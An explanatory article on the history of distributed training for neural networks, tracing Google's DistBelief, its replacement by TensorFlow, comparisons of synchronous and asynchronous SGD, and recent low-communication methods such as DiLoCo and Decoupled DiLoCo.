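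The fall in errors came more from the change of model than from DistBelief. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google, which had all recently succeeded with deep networks for speech. Only Google had DistBelief. It could shorten training times for Google's speech team, which would let the team use more data or try more designs.

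### Other products and research

Abadi and colleagues reported that more than 50 teams at Google and other Alphabet companies had deployed neural networks using DistBelief. The products included Search, advertising, Photos, Maps and Street View, Translate and YouTube.

Street View is the best-documented case. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes networks, trained with DistBelief, that read house numbers from photographs. Earlier systems located the number, split it into digits, and then identified each digit. The new network did all three at once, directly from the pixels. It identified 97.84% of single digits correctly, a record for that task, and was over 90% accurate on a harder collection with tens of millions of street numbers. The advance in method was the use of a single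 network, and DistBelief made it practical to train large versions of that network on Google's images.

In May 2013, Google released a photo search that let people search their own pictures for thousands of concepts, such as a flower or a jet ski, without having labeled them (Rosenberg, *Improving Photo Search*, 2013). The software generated tags from the image and combined them with other information, including any text and data stored by the camera. Rosenberg reported that, on Google's test set, the new models had double the average precision of other approaches the team had tried. Average precision measures how well the right pictures rank ahead of wrong ones. For Search, Abadi and colleagues cited an October 2015 Bloomberg article about RankBrain, a system that helps Google interpret queries, but they gave no measure of DistBelief's contribution.

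A separate list of research projects that used DistBelief included word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists, and Gorila, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that trained on many machines at once to play Atari games. It also included Inception, which had the best classification performance in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Google's researchers trained both Inception and the Street View network on DistBelief, but these were convolutional networks, like the Toronto network and unlike the earlier one that found cats.

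The count of 50 teams doesn't show how large their networks were. DistBelief could run finished networks as well as train them, and a team could use it on only a few machines. It also handled the communication between machines, so users didn't have to program it themselves. For many of the 50 teams, that convenience may have mattered more than the ability to train a billion parameters.

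## Why TensorFlow replaced DistBelief, and what became of asynchronous training

DistBelief worked well for teams whose networks and training methods resembled those its developers had planned for. In a 2016 conference paper on TensorFlow, Abadi and colleagues explained where it fell short for more ambitious users. Researchers described a network in a Python-based script by combining ready-made layers, which were written in C++ for speed. Anyone who wanted a new kind of layer had to program it in C++, a less familiar language. One such layer was attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others and later became central to language models.

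Adding new update rules was harder still, because it meant changing the parameter server. The server was also written in C++, while most users wrote their models in languages such as Python and Lua, as Abadi and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper. It offered one command for fetching parameters and one for sending changes, but some methods need to change several related parameters together, and others would cause less network traffic if the server did more of the calculation.

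Every replica also followed the same fixed cycle of fetching parameters, computing gradients and sending them back. This doesn't suit recurrent networks, which contain loops, or adversarial networks, which take turns training against each other. Nor does it suit reinforcement learning, where the error depends on a separate program, such as a video game. The 2016 paper's claim that the cycle "fails" for such models is a little strong. The cycle evidently made this work awkward but not impossible, since Abadi and colleagues had listed both a recurrent network and a reinforcement-learning project among the research done with DistBelief in their 2015 white paper.

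The team designed DistBelief for large clusters of ordinary processors. They added GPU support once it became clear that convolutional networks needed it, but the system remained hard to scale down. Many researchers wanted to refine a model on a single workstation before training it on a cluster, and product teams wanted to run the finished model on a phone. They often had to use or build separate software for each. Google never released DistBelief's code, so outside researchers could reimplement its methods but couldn't run the system or improve it.

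### A graph in place of the parameter server

A DistBelief model consisted of a few complex layers. TensorFlow breaks the same model into many small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or adding two lists. These operations form a graph whose links carry data between them. If a link crosses from one machine to another, TensorFlow inserts one operation to send the data and another to receive it. It also computes gradients automatically by combining the known gradient of each small operation, so a researcher can build a new layer in Python without writing its backward pass.

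The parameters are part of this graph too, stored in nodes called variables that other nodes read or change. On a cluster, some machines usually still hold the shared parameters while others compute gradients, but all of them run the same software and can execute any part of the graph. This is why Abadi and colleagues wrote that in TensorFlow "there is no such thing as a parameter server".

An update rule called momentum illustrates what changed for a researcher. Ordinary SGD uses only the latest gradient, while momentum builds up a velocity, v, from successive gradients:

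v′ = μv + g

w′ = w − ηv′

Here g is the gradient of parameter w, η is the learning rate, and μ, often 0.9, sets how much of the old velocity remains. Suppose w starts at 0.50, η is 0.01, μ is 0.9, and the gradient is 2 for two steps. Both SGD and momentum first move w to 0.48. SGD then moves it to 0.46, while momentum moves it to 0.442 because the velocity has grown from 2 to 3.8.

A DistBelief shard running SGD only had to subtract a number from each parameter. Momentum also required it to store a velocity for each parameter and update both values, so someone had to change the server's data format and code. In TensorFlow, the researcher creates a second variable for the velocities and writes the two update formulas in Python.

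The same flexibility can reduce network traffic. One language model in the 2016 paper had a vocabulary of 40,000 words, and its last layer had 512 parameters for each word, or about 20 million. Sampled softmax compares the right word with a random sample of the others at each training step, instead of with all of them. With a sample of 512 words, this cut the layer's data transfer and computation by a factor of 78. TensorFlow's users could write such a method themselves and run parts of it on the machines that held the parameters.

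Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that a parameter server could have offered most of these features with enough engineering, and other systems had already overcome some of DistBelief's limits. The TensorFlow team chose the graph because it made experiments easier. But users had to define the whole graph before running it, and some were already finding this restrictive in 2016, especially for reinforcement learning.

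### Moving Inception to TensorFlow

Google's engineers had to rebuild their existing models for TensorFlow. The white paper describes how they rebuilt Inception, an image network that had done very well in the 2014 ImageNet contest. It had only 13.6 million parameters but required 36,000 operations as a TensorFlow graph. Training involves chance, so a small mistake might show up only as slightly worse accuracy after hours of computation. The engineers therefore set the learning rate to zero and checked that the old and new versions gave the same error. This check exposed a fault in how they had set the starting parameters. They also made the program work on one machine before running it on several.

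The TensorFlow version trained six times faster than the DistBelief version. Abadi and colleagues did not break down this gain, and several things had changed at once, including the division of the computation into small operations, the scheduling and the mathematical libraries. A change of hardware may also have contributed. Libraries alone can make a large difference. In a later test on a single GPU, a training step for a version of the Toronto network took 81 milliseconds in TensorFlow and 324 in Caffe, a rival system with less efficient code for convolutions. The gain did not come from compressing the numbers sent between machines. TensorFlow often shortened them from 32 bits to 16, but DistBelief had used similar compression.

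Google released TensorFlow as open source in November 2015, under the Apache 2.0 license. Dozens of DistBelief users at Google had already switched to it. By November 2016, more than 150 teams at Google had used TensorFlow, and people had downloaded it over a million times.

Google has since moved to newer software for its largest models. JAX is a Python library that computes gradients automatically and compiles programs for GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. MaxText, Google's open-source program for training language models, is built on JAX (Le Fil IA, *Google améliore son framework open source MaxText pour l'entraînement sur contextes longs*, 2026). In September 2026, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues reported in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* that they had used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on TPUs. Pathways, described in *Pathways* (2022),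 coordinates computations across large numbers of TPUs, and Google uses it to train its Gemini models.

### Testing synchronous against asynchronous training

TensorFlow's developers originally designed it for asynchronous training, like DistBelief. But its graph also let users change how replicas coordinated their updates, so researchers could compare asynchronous and synchronous training within one system. Chen, Pan and colleagues made this comparison in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016), mostly on the Inception model.

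They first measured staleness in an asynchronous run with 40 workers (replicas). Gradients for the top layer were on average 14.5 updates old when they reached the parameter server, and those for the bottom layer 39. A worker reads the bottom layer's parameters first, on the way up through the network, and sends that layer's gradients last, on the way back down. In the meantime, each of the other 39 workers completes about one update. Layer 12, in the middle of the network, averaged only 11.4, so staleness did not rise steadily from top to bottom.

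Chen and colleagues measured how much this harms a model by training a small network to recognize handwritten digits with deliberately old gradients. With fresh gradients, it misclassified 0.36% of the test digits. The error rose to 0.47% when the gradients were on average 20 updates old, and to 0.79% at 50. Above 15, training became unstable, and they had to introduce the staleness gradually, much as DistBelief's warm start had done. At 20 and above, they also lowered the initial learning rate. Some runs still failed, and they reported the best ones, so these figures probably understate the harm.

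Synchronous training has no stale gradients, but each step must wait for the slowest worker. With 100 workers, the 98th gradient arrived within 2 seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one did in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore added backup workers. If an update needs 100 gradients, 106 workers compute one each, and the server uses the first 100 and discards the rest. Sandblaster had also given work to extra machines near the end of a batch, but it needed a result for every portion. SGD can lose a few gradients with little harm because each mini-batch is a random sample.

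On Inception, synchronous training with backup workers was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate than asynchronous training with a similar number of workers. It finished 6 hours sooner with 106 workers and 18 hours sooner with 212, mainly because it needed fewer passes through the data. With 53 workers, it took 3 hours longer, which fits the other evidence because fewer workers mean less staleness. On PixelCNN, a network that generates images, asynchronous training with 8 or 16 workers did worse than a single worker.

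Chen and colleagues also warned against judging a training method by its early progress. In one comparison, Inception reached 75% accuracy 1.5 times as fast with a low learning rate as with a higher one, but its final accuracy was lower. The DistBelief team had compared methods for training its speech model by how long they took to reach 16% accuracy. That comparison shows how quickly Downpour SGD reached 16%, but not whether it would have produced the best final model.

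Despite these results, asynchronous training might still have been the right choice in 2012 for a large cluster of ordinary processors. Chen and colleagues used GPUs, which are so much faster that hundreds of machines can do work that once took thousands. With fewer machines, synchronous training has fewer stragglers to wait for.

### Large training runs in 2025 and 2026

Synchronous training became the standard for the largest models. In the February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dean explained that Google's early processors were so slow that the team needed asynchronous training to use enough of them. TPUs changed this because Google connects them with very fast links in groups called pods. Good networks between data centers then let Google train synchronously across several pods and metropolitan areas, as it did for Gemini 1.5.

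A training step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, so a delay of 50 milliseconds between distant data centers adds little. Bandwidth matters more, because the connection must be able to exchange all the gradients within the time of one step.

Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who took part in the same interview, was glad to give up asynchronous training because its results were not repeatable. They could depend on whether a web crawler was running on the same machine. Dean replied, "I love asynchrony", and suggested recording the order of the updates so that researchers could replay a run exactly. Shazeer thought this would help researchers find faults but not compare two runs, because after changing one setting they still would not know whether that setting or the timing had caused the difference. Dean thought even larger runs might need some asynchrony again. He said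 Pathways already supported it, but Google was not yet using that ability for Gemini.

Asynchronous training might return for two reasons. First, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on electricity and cooling were forcing companies to spread the largest clusters over several data centers. Second, failures become routine in clusters this large. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and in a fully synchronous run each failure can stop the whole cluster.

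### DiLoCo

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) reduces the need for fast connections by letting groups of chips, called learners, train separately for many steps. Each learner starts from the same parameters and works on its own data. After H steps, the system calculates how far each learner has moved, averages these changes and treats the average as a gradient:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

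Here M is the number of learners, θ_old contains the parameters they started from, and θ_m contains those that learner m has reached. A second optimizer, which uses a form of momentum, then applies Δ to the shared parameters. Without momentum and with a learning rate of 1, this sets the shared parameters to the average of the learners' parameters. If two learners start at 10 and reach 6 and 8, the new value is 7.

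Downpour SGD could also let replicas train locally between exchanges, but it added up their changes, whereas DiLoCo averages them. In the earlier example, adding up the changes from 20 replicas moved w from 10 to −10, while averaging them would have moved it to 9. Averaging avoids the overshoot, and learners can still make good progress because they take many steps before each exchange.

DiLoCo reduces total communication by a factor of H, but the learners still exchange all the parameters at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one fragment of the model at a time and lets the learners keep computing during the transfer. In both versions, every learner must wait for the slowest one.

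Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared parameters. It collects a fragment of the parameters from the learners that are ready, combines their changes and sends the result back, while the learners continue training. A learner that fails drops out of the average until it recovers. The syncer needs only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer updated one at each step, so each fragment was updated every 24 steps.

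The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes its system as a parameter-server design inspired by DistBelief. As in DistBelief, the shared parameters are divided among ordinary processors, and a failure in one replica does not stop the rest. The largest difference is that Decoupled DiLoCo never applies a gradient to parameters newer than those used to compute it. Learners apply their own gradients locally and send the resulting parameters. Some delay remains, because an updated fragment of the parameters arrives two steps after the exchange begins, and a learner returning from a failure may have old parameters. The system also records the order of events so that engineers can replay a run, as Dean had proposed to Shazeer.

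An experiment with a model of 2 billion parameters shows the benefit of the brief wait. Eight learners ran on two generations of TPU with different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the model averaged 54.4% on text tests and 37.6% on image tests, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it proceeded as soon as one learner was ready, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. With the brief wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the scores were 55.3% and 37.0%. Proceeding after one learner, the arrangement closest to Downpour SGD, was therefore a poor choice even without stale gradients.

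The team tested resistance to failures by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which meant one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. In announcing *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) compared this with 27% for conventional training that could not continue on the remaining chips after a failure. A fairer comparison is with a conventional system that could continue, which the team also tested in the paper and which achieved 58%.

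A model of 5 billion parameters trained through these simulated failures scored nearly as well as one trained conventionally without any, with 69.8% against 70.1% on text and 58.6% against 58.7% on images. After further training on instructions and other tasks, the differences were larger. The model from Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than the conventional model on a knowledge test (18.3% against 21.4%) but higher on a math test (28.7% against 23.8%).

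Google DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Leading models are much larger, and Douillard still described tight synchronization as highly effective for them. The experiments used thousands of real chips at most, so the results for a million chips are only predictions about hardware failures.

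Asynchronous methods are also used in reinforcement learning for language models, where one program generates answers and another learns from them. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system that runs the two programs on separate machines. The system trains only a small add-on to the model, so each update can be just a few megabytes. The generating program can keep working while the other trains, but some of its answers may then come from slightly outdated parameters. Downpour SGD accepted a similar staleness in its gradients.
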